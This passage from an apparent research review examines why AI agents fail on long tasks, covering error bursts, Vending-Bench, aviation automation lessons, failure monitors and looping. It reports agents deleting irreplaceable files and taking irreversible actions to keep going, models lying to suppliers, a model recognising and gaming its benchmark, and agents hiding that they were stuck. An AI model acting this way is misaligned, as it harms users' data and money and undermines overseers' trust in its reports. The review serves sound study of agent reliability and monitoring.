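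Wrong steps came in bursts. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a right step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. A simple model shows what these figures imply. Suppose the next step depends only on whether the current one is right or wrong. Let *a* be the chance of an error after a right step, *b* the chance of an error after a wrong step, and *w* the long-run share of wrong steps. Moves into error must balance moves out of it:

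(1 − w)a = w(1 − b), so w = a / (a + 1 − b)

An average burst lasts 1 / (1 − b) steps.

| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Error after a right step (*a*) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Error after a wrong step (*b*) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Share of all steps that are wrong (*w*) | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Average length of a burst | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Average stretch of right steps between bursts | 33 steps | 19 steps |

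In this model, a software agent usually gets out of a burst within two steps. A run that begins with a correct step comes close to the 4.8% error rate after about three more steps and then stays there. Step 100 is therefore no riskier than step 10, so bursts alone do not produce a late collapse.

They also do not prove that one error causes the next, although Rahman and colleagues describe a wrong step as making another 11 to 14 times more likely. Suppose that in one hard run out of every 20, the agent gets 65% of steps wrong, while in the other 19 it gets 2% wrong. Suppose also that within each run, every step is independent of the one before. When all the steps are pooled, an error follows a wrong step 42% of the time and a right step 3.2% of the time, almost the same as the real figures. A wrong step in the pooled data is mostly a sign that the run is one of the hard ones. Repeating the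 same task many times, and comparing runs that made an error at a given step with runs that did not, would better show whether errors cause more errors or some runs are just harder.

Other evidence from the study does suggest that mistakes have lasting consequences. Agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Language models classified each mistake as new or as following from an earlier one, and the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. A correct step can still build on a damaged file or a false result, so two wrong steps in a row can cause a 50-step run to fail.

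The agents never detected their first mistake in 38.5% of the runs that had one, and without an error message they caught it only about one time in seven. Recovery depended heavily on feedback. In software tasks, their reasoning overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases, but they still solved 72% of the tasks because failing tests exposed what they had missed. In computer-use tasks, they usually detected the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues treat these contrasts as provisional because they rest on smaller samples.

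The last step also looked correct in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs. This is partly expected, since about 89% to 95% of all steps are correct under the simple model. But it counts against decompensation as the usual explanation, because a decompensating agent should be visibly struggling when the run ends, whereas in these runs the problem was hidden and the agent was not containing it.

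### Agents that run a shop

The idea that agents fall apart over long periods comes in large part from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate the machine. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and at each step the model received only the most recent 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It could save anything else in notes or a database.

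The benchmark tests whether an agent's actions stay consistent with one developing picture of its goal and plan, which *The Horizon Gap* calls coherence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its five runs varied enormously, and in the worst it sold nothing.

That run began to go wrong when the agent believed an order had arrived before it had. It told its assistant, a second agent that handled the physical work, to stock the machine with goods that weren't there. It also wrongly believed the business would fail after ten days without sales. The agent looked for a support team that did not exist, sent increasingly urgent emails to imaginary executives and announced it was closing the business. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

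This is a collapse, but it fits a mistaken belief better than decompensation. The agent had not been containing a growing problem before the breakdown, and checking whether the delivery had arrived would have removed the original problem. Backlund and Petersson also found no clear relation between when runs failed and when the context window filled up.

The quieter failures don't fit decompensation any better, because effort climbs in decompensation while results hold, whereas these agents did less and less and sales stopped. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped about 82% of the way through. OpenAI's o3-mini spent long periods waiting for the next day. All the models used their tools much less after about 120 simulated days, although the average partly reflects how few runs lasted that long.

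Newer models have largely overcome this kind of breakdown. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' sequel to its original benchmark, agents run the machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders than in the original. The top models use tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of deterioration. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of $15,515.

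The remaining problems are different. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models grew their initial $500 to average balances between $9,235 (Claude Opus 5.5) and $14,428 (GPT-6 Sol), and that all three lied to suppliers. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came only 12th. The model recognised the benchmark, suspected that closures and complaints were part of the test, and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. This cost it money, but it did not collapse late in the run.

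Recent agents still struggle with harder versions of the task. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of 20 machines with a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. Orders take three days to arrive, every visit to a machine costs money, and unsold goods expire. Four of the five agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, earned less than a program that managed stock by fixed rules. They often improved one measure of the business but lost the gain to excess stock or the cost of visits. These low earnings show poor management but not necessarily a late collapse, because an agent can manage equally poorly from the first day to the last.

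A test with real money was too short to reveal much about endurance. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money and made 12 sales between them. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, but sold nothing. Businesses that never attracted customers can't show whether an agent would collapse after early success.

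### Which late failures fit decompensation

Most of the failures in these studies fit compounding error, as long as the formula allows for errors that last. An agent makes a mistake, seldom repairs it and carries the consequences forward, and a longer task gives it more chances to make one. Many such runs seem to fail late only because someone checks the result late. The sharp drops in the hidden-chain task and HORIZON are harder to explain with a constant risk, but they meet at most the fourth condition. Neither study shows that the agents were offsetting a growing problem before success fell.

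The closest matches come from a safety audit by Rahman and colleagues. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. Rahman and colleagues flagged 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. Many came late in long runs, when agents cleared files or shut down processes to keep going.

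A disk that is filling up is a growing disturbance. Deleting files offsets it only while there are files left to delete, and the passing score doesn't show what was lost. Three of the four conditions are present. The fourth, a sudden loss of control, is missing because the agent finished its task before it ran out of files to delete. If the task had been longer, the next deletion might have removed something the agent needed.

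An incident that Wang, Bai and colleagues recount from a deployed email system lacks a different condition, compensation. Agents kept saving large attachments and adding to their memory files, and each action seemed reasonable, until the mail server filled up and stopped working. As in decompensation, the problem grew while everything looked normal, and the end was abrupt. But the agents had no record of how much they had stored and made no attempt to offset the growth, so the data accumulated unnoticed.

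Rahman and colleagues could not trace about 43% of failed runs to a first mistake or single turning point; the failure built up over several weak decisions. These runs are the largest group of possible decompensation cases. Decompensation should look like gradual failure to an annotator who searches for one decisive error, but slow drift looks the same. Measuring the effort behind each unit of progress would help tell them apart.

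## Warning signs before a collapse

A decompensating system's results look normal until it reaches its limit, so whoever has to take over needs to know before then that it is working increasingly hard.

### The silent autopilot

In 1985 the autopilot of a China Airlines 747 silently compensated for a slow loss of power in an outer engine until it could compensate no further. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control, and it was badly damaged. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, imagined the captain handing control to the first officer instead. The first officer would have had to keep turning the controls further, and would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The crew would then have looked for the cause while the aircraft was still flying normally.

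On another flight, a remark of this kind did help. A flight engineer noticed the fuel dropping in a tank that should not have been feeding any engine. He didn't know why, but he told the captain, who then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. A leak had left the aircraft about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been compensating. The turned wheel had been visible to all three crew members. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a simulator, the flight engineer missed the wheel again, although he had read the accident report. An agent's trajectory similarly records every retry and repair, but nobody will notice them without reading it.

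Norman blamed the lack of feedback to the crew rather than the automation itself. In one of his cases, a captain became incapacitated while landing, and the first officer didn't notice because this captain rarely answered anyway. Norman thought that a program could easily report one specific kind of extra effort, but that reporting whatever happened to matter, in a way that informed crews without irritating them, would take more intelligence than the automation of 1989 had. Language models can at least put such a report into words.

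*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) describes the more dangerous case of automation that has all three traits. Automation is strong when it has the authority to act on its own, and silent when people can't easily see what it is doing or will do next. It is wrong when its actions fit its model of the world but not the actual situation. The paper's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Software that relied on a single sensor wrongly registered the nose as too high and pushed it down. It could start again five seconds after stopping. The pilots in the first crash did not know the software existed.

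In the 737 MAX case, the automation caused the disturbance and the pilots had to compensate, which reverses the usual roles in decompensation. A report of the automation's effort would still have helped, because repeated nose-down commands in an aircraft that is flying normally point to the cause. In his 2025 talk, Woods extended the warning to AI, arguing that more capable agents with more authority do more damage when they misbehave.

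### What effort looks like in an agent

The number of tokens an agent uses per unit of progress can be misleading by itself. Suppose an agent uses 20,000 tokens on each of five subtasks and 60,000 on the sixth. The sixth may be harder, but if 40,000 of the 60,000 went to repairing the first five, the agent is using up capacity to keep its earlier results intact.

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (August 2026) measured something close to this in simulated household robots controlled by language models. Its "recovery cost" covers the time from when a run leaves its normal course until it returns. At each step, the measure compares the run's planning, movement, lost progress and risk with those of undisturbed runs at the same stage. It then adds up the excess and divides it by the work that remained when the trouble began.

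Disturbances raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3. Two of the ten methods tested, Reflexion and CoPAL, completed nearly the same share of tasks (56.3% and 55.8%), but Reflexion's recovery cost was 57.3 and CoPAL's was 11.9. A supervisor who saw only the success rates would miss this difference. A low recovery cost isn't always a good sign, though. ReAct had the lowest but completed only 38.5% of its tasks, perhaps because it made little attempt to recover.

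### How much stress a system can take

The same study measures how bad conditions can get before performance becomes unacceptable. The experimenters disturb the robot's surroundings or instructions at a stress level λ between 0 and 1. At each level they compare task progress, completed conditions, recovery cost, instability and safety violations with a minimum standard for each. Each comparison gives a ratio that equals 1 when the system just meets the standard and is higher when it does better. The ratios describe the poorer runs, which an average could hide.

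The operational margin *M* is the average of the *k* worst ratios, minus 1:

M(λ) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k − 1

The stress capacity λ* is the largest stress at which this margin is still zero or more:

λ* = sup {λ ∈ [0, 1] : M(λ) ≥ 0}

Suppose *k* is 2 and the two worst ratios are 0.95 and 1.10 at a stress of 0.6, and 0.70 and 0.90 at a stress of 0.8. The margins are 0.025 and −0.2. If the experimenters tested no level in between, the stress capacity is 0.6. The system counts as acceptable at 0.6 even though one ratio is below its standard, because the other makes up for it. This trade is questionable if the low ratio is the one for safety.

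CoPAL had the highest stress capacity, 0.85. AgentEvolver had the lowest, 0.21, although it completed 49% of its tasks. CycleVLA completed only 22% but had a stress capacity of 0.72, so meeting the minimum standard must require much less than completing a task.

Stress capacity also shows where a robot's limit is, but not how the robot performs beyond it. Two robots may both have a stress capacity of 0.5, yet at a stress of 0.6 one may have a margin of −0.05 and the other −0.8. Only the second is brittle, and telling them apart requires the whole curve of *M*. The experimenters also chose the disturbances in advance, whereas graceful extensibility in Woods's sense concerns surprises.

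An attempt to improve one system shows why effort should be measured alongside results. The researchers added a monitor that detected repeated waiting and told the planner to do something productive or stop. Completion under stress rose from 83% to 92%, but the system worked nearly three times as hard to recover, with recovery cost rising from 36.7 to 99.6.

Measuring a system's stress capacity requires many runs under controlled conditions. The results can help someone decide which jobs to give the system, but a supervisor watching a run needs a signal from that run.

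### Conflicts that an agent names and leaves unresolved

One warning sign could be in the agent's own words. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) studied coding agents that explicitly acknowledge a conflict in their reasoning and then take an action that doesn't resolve it, a pattern they call strained coherence. An agent resolves a conflict if it gathers information that could settle it, argues for one side, or changes its plan to accommodate both. Admitting uncertainty and choosing the best available option doesn't count as strained coherence, and neither does trying a really different approach.

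In one run, an agent had to work out from data which variables influenced which others, knowing that nothing influenced variable U. Its algorithm returned two arrows pointing into U, meaning that two variables influenced it. The agent wrote that this contradicted the constraint, then reversed the arrows. It never questioned the data or the algorithm, and the run failed.

Pandya and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read complete trajectories from a benchmark of command-line tasks and flag this pattern.

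| Agent's model | Flagged runs that failed | Unflagged runs that failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (44 runs) | 15 of 16 (94%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 47 points |
| Gemma4-31B (43 runs) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 17 of 31 (55%) | 20 points |

The Qwen gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), and it barely changed when the researchers left out three runs used as examples in the judge's instructions. The Gemma gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.31). Thirteen Gemma runs contained no recorded reasoning, so the judge had nothing to flag. That can't fully explain the Gemma result, because among Gemma runs with a moderate amount of reasoning, the flagged ones failed less often than the others.

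Even the Qwen result may have little to do with strained coherence. Counting words such as "however" and "wait" separated failures from successes by 51 points, slightly more than the judge did. When each method picked out 16 runs, 15 of the judge's picks failed, as did 14 of the word counter's. No human checked whether the flagged passages fitted the definition. Hard tasks probably also produce more contradictions for an agent to remark on, so a flag may reflect the task's difficulty more than how the run was going.

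The signal also comes late. In failed runs with a flag, the first one appeared a median of 84% of the way through for Qwen, with nine reasoning steps left, and 83% for Gemma, with five left. By then the agent has done most of its work and may have built a good deal of it on the mistake. The real warning would be even shorter, because Pandya and colleagues count from the agent's acknowledgement, but the pattern is complete only when the agent acts. In the run about variable U, the agent noted the contradiction at step 19 and reversed the arrows at step 45. The judge could also read how each run ended, which a live monitor can't do.

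In these runs, the first named conflict did not usually appear well before the end, which it should have if conflicts had piled up during a long quiet phase. In 13 of the 28 Qwen failures, no conflict was flagged. Strained coherence may more often mark the point where an agent is already losing control than the period when it is still coping.

### How early a failure shows

An agent's stated confidence is little better as an early warning. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had agents built on five open models rate their confidence at every step of difficult research questions. The researchers scored these ratings by AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence scored 0.60 halfway through a run, was still below 0.70 at the 90% point, and reached 0.85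 at the end.

Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to changes of direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs changed direction at least once, and the average was 8.5 changes per run. An agent's doubt about a search it is about to abandon does little to predict its final answer. In command-line tasks, where earlier actions leave lasting changes, the halfway scores were higher, between 0.66 and 0.78. Decompensation also depends on lasting effects, so these tasks are a more promising place to look for early signs.

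But scores like these can be high even if a monitor uses no information from the run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent solves one task nine times in ten and another only once in ten. A predictor that labels every attempt at the second task as risky scores 0.90 across the 20 runs without using any data from them, but it scores 0.5 within either task.

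Early in a run, monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 at distinguishing an agent's successes from its failures on the same task, though the signal strengthened later. Stopping runs early to save computing became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. Probes that read a model's internal activations were also weak early on. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) had found that activations predict failure before an agent's behaviour does. Both findings could be true if early activations mostly reflect how hard the task is.

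Early warning seems easier when something is wrong from the start. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), where agents received unreliable tool results, a simple statistical model could separate many later failures from successes after the first tool call, using features such as how closely the words of the question matched those of the result. A problem that builds up over a hundred steps may give no such early sign.

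### Reserves and asking for help

If warnings come late, recovery depends more on the resources that are still available. For an agent, the equivalent of the fire commander's uncommitted crews is unused budget, a saved earlier state, or a person who can still take over.

Agents judge their budgets poorly. *BAGEN* (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict upper and lower limits on their remaining spending at each step, and to alert the user when they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were likely to fail. More capable agents were only somewhat better at this (a correlation of about 0.35). Stopping early saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, and training improved the agents' alerts.

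Keeping enough budget for a second attempt can help more than intervening in the first. Li and colleagues compared agents that paused to rethink whenever their confidence dropped with agents that finished, checked their final confidence and started again if it was low. Restarting produced more correct answers for a similar number of steps. These were research tasks, in which a failed search leaves nothing to undo. To restart, a coding agent also needs a copy of its files saved before the mistake.

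Other reserves are in the systems around the agent. Sayali Patil, an infrastructure engineer writing in VentureBeat, describes an agent that restarts a slow service without knowing that 87% of a shared connection pool is in use. The restart overloads everything that depends on the pool. Patil proposes a shared budget of spare capacity that every agent's actions draw on. An agent would have to wait or call a person when the budget fell below a set level. The proposal closely resembles a fire commander's rule about reserves, but Patil reports no test of it.

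A person can help a stuck agent only if the agent asks. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks and let agents question a simulated colleague. Most gaps become apparent only after work begins. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts, but 39% when it had to ask for the missing ones. That 39% was the best result of four models, all since superseded. On the programming tasks, none solved more than 10%, and none asked about more than 36% of the gaps.

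The scoring makes the drop look steeper, because an agent must fill every gap to pass. An agent that fills each of four gaps 60% of the time, independently, fills all four 13% of the time. Even so, the agents often failed to ask when they had reason to. In 45% of the Claude failures that the study classed as alignment failures, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work without telling the person who could have helped.

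Training can change this. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming.

Real people correct an agent's mistakes less reliably than simulated users do. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) recorded 79 sessions in which agents made plans for 19 participants. After an incorrect plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of a simulated user's replies. The agents also asked poorly targeted questions, which uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan and 32% to 41% of similar facts that would not.

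Both studies concern missing information. Asking which database column to use is different from reporting that repairs are getting harder, so *BAGEN* comes closer to testing whether agents call for help before they run out of capacity.

### False alarms

An alarm could catch every failure by going off in every run. Li and colleagues' results come close to this at the halfway point. About 62% of their runs failed, so their average figures imply roughly the following for every 100 runs:

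| Alarm | Flagged, out of 62 failing runs | Flagged, out of 38 successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway, confidence below 80% | 38 | 18 |
| Halfway, confidence below 90% | 60 | 33 |
| At the end, confidence below 80% | 29 | 2 |
| At the end, confidence below 90% | 47 | 6 |

The more sensitive halfway alarm catches nearly every failure but also interrupts 33 of the 38 runs that would have succeeded. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a monitor that predicted failures well on recorded runs but lowered the success rate when it intervened, because it disrupted runs that were going well.

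False alarms become a bigger problem as agents improve. The strained coherence judge flagged 15 of 28 failing Qwen runs and one of 16 successful ones. If those rates held for an agent that fails only 5% of the time, 1,000 runs would produce about 27 correct flags and 59 false ones. Fewer than a third of the flags would be correct, compared with 94% in the study.

How much this matters depends on the response to an alarm. If a flag is right with probability *p*, a rescue is worth *B*, and disturbing a good run costs *C*, responding pays when

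pB > (1 − p)C

At *p* = 0.31, the benefit of the rescue must be at least 2.2 times the harm from the disturbance. Stopping the run could easily fail that test. Saving a copy of the files, or sending a supervisor a short note on how much of the last hour was spent on repairs, disrupts the work so little that it could pass even if most alarms are false. Norman preferred regular, unobtrusive reports of this kind to alarms, having seen cockpits in which every instrument had its own threshold and buzzer.

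## Agents that repeat the same action

Repetition is the easiest sign of trouble to find in an agent's trajectory, and it is easy to misread. An agent that runs the same command forty times is stuck if it is ignoring the results, but not if it is waiting for a slow server.

### A test for getting stuck

An agent is stuck if it meets three conditions:

1. The behaviour made sense when the agent began it.
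2. The agent has since received evidence that the behaviour no longer works.
3. The agent continues anyway.

The test requires that the evidence reach the model. If the harness cuts error messages out of the context window, the model has no reason to change course, and the fault lies in the harness. The test also excludes plain mistakes, such as clicking a button that was never on the page. Woods and Branlat described the pattern more strictly, as over-reliance on past successes. Many loops in agent studies involve an action that looked reasonable but never worked, so they fit the pattern only loosely.

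A sensible retry can turn into a failure to revise without any change in the action. Suppose a tool call fails, and there is a 90% chance that the fault is temporary, in which case each retry has a 50% chance of working. Otherwise the fault is permanent. After *k* failed retries,

P(permanent) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ᵏ)

| Failed retries | Chance that the fault is permanent | Chance that the next retry works |
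|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 45% |
| 1 | 18% | 41% |
| 3 | 47% | 26% |
| 6 | 88% | 6% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.4% |

The agent is clearly right to retry once here, but an eleventh retry is almost certainly pointless. When it should stop depends on how the tool tends to fail and how many resources a retry uses, so no fixed number of repetitions proves that an agent is stuck.

Two other problems produce similar records. In the first, a model repeats a word or sentence within a single response until it reaches a length limit, as the damaged models did in Rubey and colleagues' experiment. No tool result arrives between those repetitions, so the model has no new evidence to respond to. The second is a harness without a stopping rule. If it keeps calling the model until the output passes some check, the run can continue forever, even if every response is a fair attempt. The model may also fail to revise,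 in which case it causes the repetition while the harness determines how long it lasts.

### What studies count as a loop

*TIDE* (2026), a set of measures for how agents improve during a run, counts a loop only when an agent immediately repeats the same cycle. A cycle is a series of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, or a single action that changes nothing. The first pass through a cycle doesn't count, because the agent may have learned something from it. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that fall in these repeats. An agent that walks into the edge of a grid four times in a row during a ten-action run has a loop ratio of 30%, because only the last three attempts count.

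Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, had a loop ratio of 32.0% on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. The ratio is a share of actions, not of games, so it could reflect brief loops in most games or near-constant looping in a few.

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop much more broadly. Agents start on one Wikipedia page and try to reach another within 30 steps by following links. A game contains a loop if the agent visits any page more than once, so even a single step back from a dead end counts, though that is often the right move. Every prompt lists the pages the agent has already visited, so the model has the information it needs to detect a repeat visit.

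In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave models a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another in ways the solver has to discover. They counted a loop when any sequence of three or more actions occurred at least twice in a trial, even with other actions in between. This can easily happen by chance, since someone who picked parts at random for 20 steps would repeat some three-action sequence in roughly three trials out of four.

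Because these definitions differ, the loop rates cannot be compared. A loop rate of 32% in *TIDE* means that nearly a third of all actions were wasted, while the same rate in LLM-WikiRace could mean that an agent backtracked once in every third game.

### Stronger models and harder tasks

*TIDE* tested 17 models on five tasks: stacking blocks, FrozenLake, Sudoku, simulated housework and simulated online shopping. The results were uneven, as the selection below shows.

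| Loop ratio | FrozenLake | Shopping | Blocks | Sudoku | Housework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0% | 36.7% | 15.8% | 22.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 9.8% | 4.5% | 28.5% | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 5.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7% | 9.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

*TIDE* concludes that larger models in a family loop less. This holds for Qwen3 on three of the five tasks, but the larger model looped more on FrozenLake. The 4B model's "Thinking" version, which reasons at length before it acts, looped less on FrozenLake and shopping but more on blocks and Sudoku. The strongest models hardly looped. Easy tasks don't fully explain this, because Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly looped on the shopping tasks either, though it failed more than half of them.

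Agents that operate a computer or phone through its screen looped more. On a set of Android tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B had a loop ratio of 44.8%, and the far larger Qwen3-VL-235B had 32.6%. On a set of desktop tasks, clicks made up about half of the repeated actions for most agents, which *TIDE* takes as a sign that they had trouble locating things on the screen. An agent with a sound plan may still get stuck if its clicks keep missing a button by a few pixels.

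LLM-WikiRace shows the effect of difficulty more clearly, because it separates entering a loop from recovering. On easy games, where the shortest path is three or four links, Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of games and still won 62% of those. On hard games, where the shortest path is seven or eight links, it looped in 86% and won only 10% of those. Overall success follows from these two rates. If *L* is the share of games with a loop, *r* the success rate in those games and *s* the success rate in games without one,

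success = (1 − L)s + Lr

Gemini 3 Pro won every hard game in which it didn't loop, so *s* is 1 and the formula gives 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.10, or about 23%, which matches its published score. The same *s* gives 95% for easy games, which also matches. If the model had looped as often as it did on hard games but recovered as well as on easy ones, it would have won 67%. If it had looped as rarely as on easy games but recovered as badly as on hard ones, it would have won 88%. Most of the drop from 95% to 23% comes from more frequent looping and worse recovery occurring together.

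Models can also loop equally often but recover at different rates. On games of medium difficulty, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73% of the time, but Kimi K2 recovered in 29% of those games and Llama in 17%.

Here, an agent "recovers" from a loop only if it wins the game. In one game, Claude Opus 4.5 was looking for an Indian village and landed on the page for Beri, a nearby town. Its only options were Beri again and Berry, the fruit. It chose Beri three times, noticed that it was going in circles, tried Berry and lost. The game counts as a failure to recover, even though the agent changed its behaviour.

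Across models, Ziomek and colleagues found that success fell by about one percentage point for each extra point of loop frequency. This isn't strong evidence that loops cause failure, because if agents win almost all games without loops and few games with them, the success rate will be close to one minus the loop frequency. Lost games also last the full 30 steps, so agents have more time to revisit a page than in a game they win in five steps.

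The agents' reasoning provides better evidence of a failure to revise. Ziomek and colleagues read 18 games each from Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. About two-thirds contained loops, and in nearly all of those the model wrote that it was repeating itself, but often continued. In one game, Gemini 3 spent most of steps 8 to 30 moving between the pages for Rewari and Bawal, two Indian towns, reasoning each time that the next page might list the village it was looking for. In another, it chose Athens from the Parthenon page at steps 9 and 15 for much the same reasons, noted the loop at step 26, clicked on Ephesus instead and won.

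None of these studies includes the leading models of late 2026, so the evidence about them is indirect. The newest model in LLM-WikiRace, Gemini 3.1, won 29% of hard games. If it won every game in which it didn't loop, as its predecessor did, it looped in at least 71% of hard games. In Vending-Bench 2, top models ran a profitable business over thousands of messages, which suggests they rarely get stuck in long loops on work within their ability. Earlier models looped most on tasks near the limit of their ability, and the vending results don't show how newer models behave on such tasks.

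### Starting an agent in the middle of a loop

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents act in six kinds of situation that tend to mislead them. One test starts an agent in the middle of a loop to see whether it gets out. To create this test, the researchers ran agents on simulated websites, found runs in which an agent kept repeating a useless action, and checked by hand that the website wasn't at fault. They then took the record of each run up to the third or sixth repetition and asked a range of models to choose the next action.

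The 11 models that completed the test repeated the action yet again, with no sign of noticing, in 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 59% (Llama 3.1 70B) of cases. Size and age made little difference. Three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, had rates of 31% to 35%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 33%, did worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models are now old. Another model judged the responses, and it agreed with human labels only 76% of the time in a wider sample, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

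The scoring also doesn't cover agents that notice they are repeating an action and repeat it anyway, even though Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 often did this in LLM-WikiRace. A response gets full marks if the agent acknowledges the repetition and does something else, partial marks if it does something else without comment, and none if it repeats the action unaware.

The reasons an agent gives for its actions can mislead. In one record, an agent looking for an old order kept clicking on element 1492, which did not exist. It said it needed page 2 of the order history, then page 1, then page 2 again. Someone who read only these explanations would think the agent was changing its mind, although it made the same click every time.

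### Why one repetition may lead to another

A language model chooses its next action by continuing the text in its context window. Each failed attempt adds a result that gives the model a reason to stop, but it also adds another example of the agent taking the same action. Models learn in training to continue patterns, so if the repeated action influences the model more than the failed results do, each repetition makes the next one more likely.

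A simpler explanation is that when an action changes nothing, the model faces the same situation as before and tends to make the same choice. The chance of another repetition would then be high from the start but would not rise as the repetitions add up.

The lockbox experiment supports the idea that unchanged observations keep a loop going. Zenkri and Brock had GPT-4o solve a simulated lockbox and, with a set probability, reported the opposite of its last action's true result. GPT-4o solved about 7 of 30 trials when all the reports were accurate and about 20 when 40% were false. The share of trials with a loop fell by roughly a quarter from about 80%. When even more reports were false, loops became more common again and success fell. A false report gives the model something new to respond to, which may push it to try an action it otherwise wouldn't.

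However, a solved trial ends early and leaves less time for repeats, so fewer loops may be a result of success rather than its cause. False reports may also have helped by leading the model to retry parts it had wrongly ruled out. Zenkri and Brock present loops only as a possible mechanism. They also tested OpenAI's o1 on a real lockbox with a robot arm. The model solved 8 of 10 trials whether it received camera images, images with depth information or a perfect description of the parts. It needed 11 steps to reach that success rate with camera images and 15 with the perfect description, but ten trials per condition are too few for this difference to be strong evidence.

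*TIDE* links loops to overconfidence because models spread their probability over fewer actions during loops than at other times. This does little to explain the loops, since a model that gave several actions substantial probability would soon leave the loop. Steps in loops will therefore mostly be ones where the model strongly favoured one action, whatever the cause.

*TIDE* also compared agents with and without their history. On FrozenLake, Phi-4-reasoning scored 22 points higher without it, on a scale of 0 to 100 that rewards early success. But its loop ratio on that game was only 1.4%, so repeated actions can't have been the main problem. For most other models, removing the history changed the score by less than six points in either direction.

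MIRAGE-Bench comes closest to directly testing whether repetition leads to more repetition, because it gives models a record full of repeated failures. However, it lacks a matched record of the same situation without the repetition. Comparing early and late repetitions in ordinary runs would not make up for this. As with bursts of errors, pooling runs that often repeat actions with runs that rarely do can make each repetition seem to increase the chance of another, even if no run becomes more likely to repeat an action.

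The studies so far give good evidence that agents persist in loops, but only weak evidence that repeating an action makes an agent more likely to repeat it again. An experimenter could settle the question by keeping the situation fixed and changing only the number of failed attempts in the record, then replacing those attempts with one sentence that reports the same failures. If models repeat the action less often after reading the sentence than after reading the full record, the earlier repetitions are causing some of the later ones.

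### The accounting agent

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells an incident that involved no attacker, from a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security firm. A financial company had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounts and let it read and change the billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a damaged version of the marker for an empty field, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent then kept trying to force a correction in an unchecked loop. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

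One or two more attempts might have been reasonable, but continuing to retry was not sensible, because a corrupted value does not repair itself. In the retry example above, there is almost no reason to continue after ten failures. The agent was also calling outside services, so this was not text repetition inside a single response.

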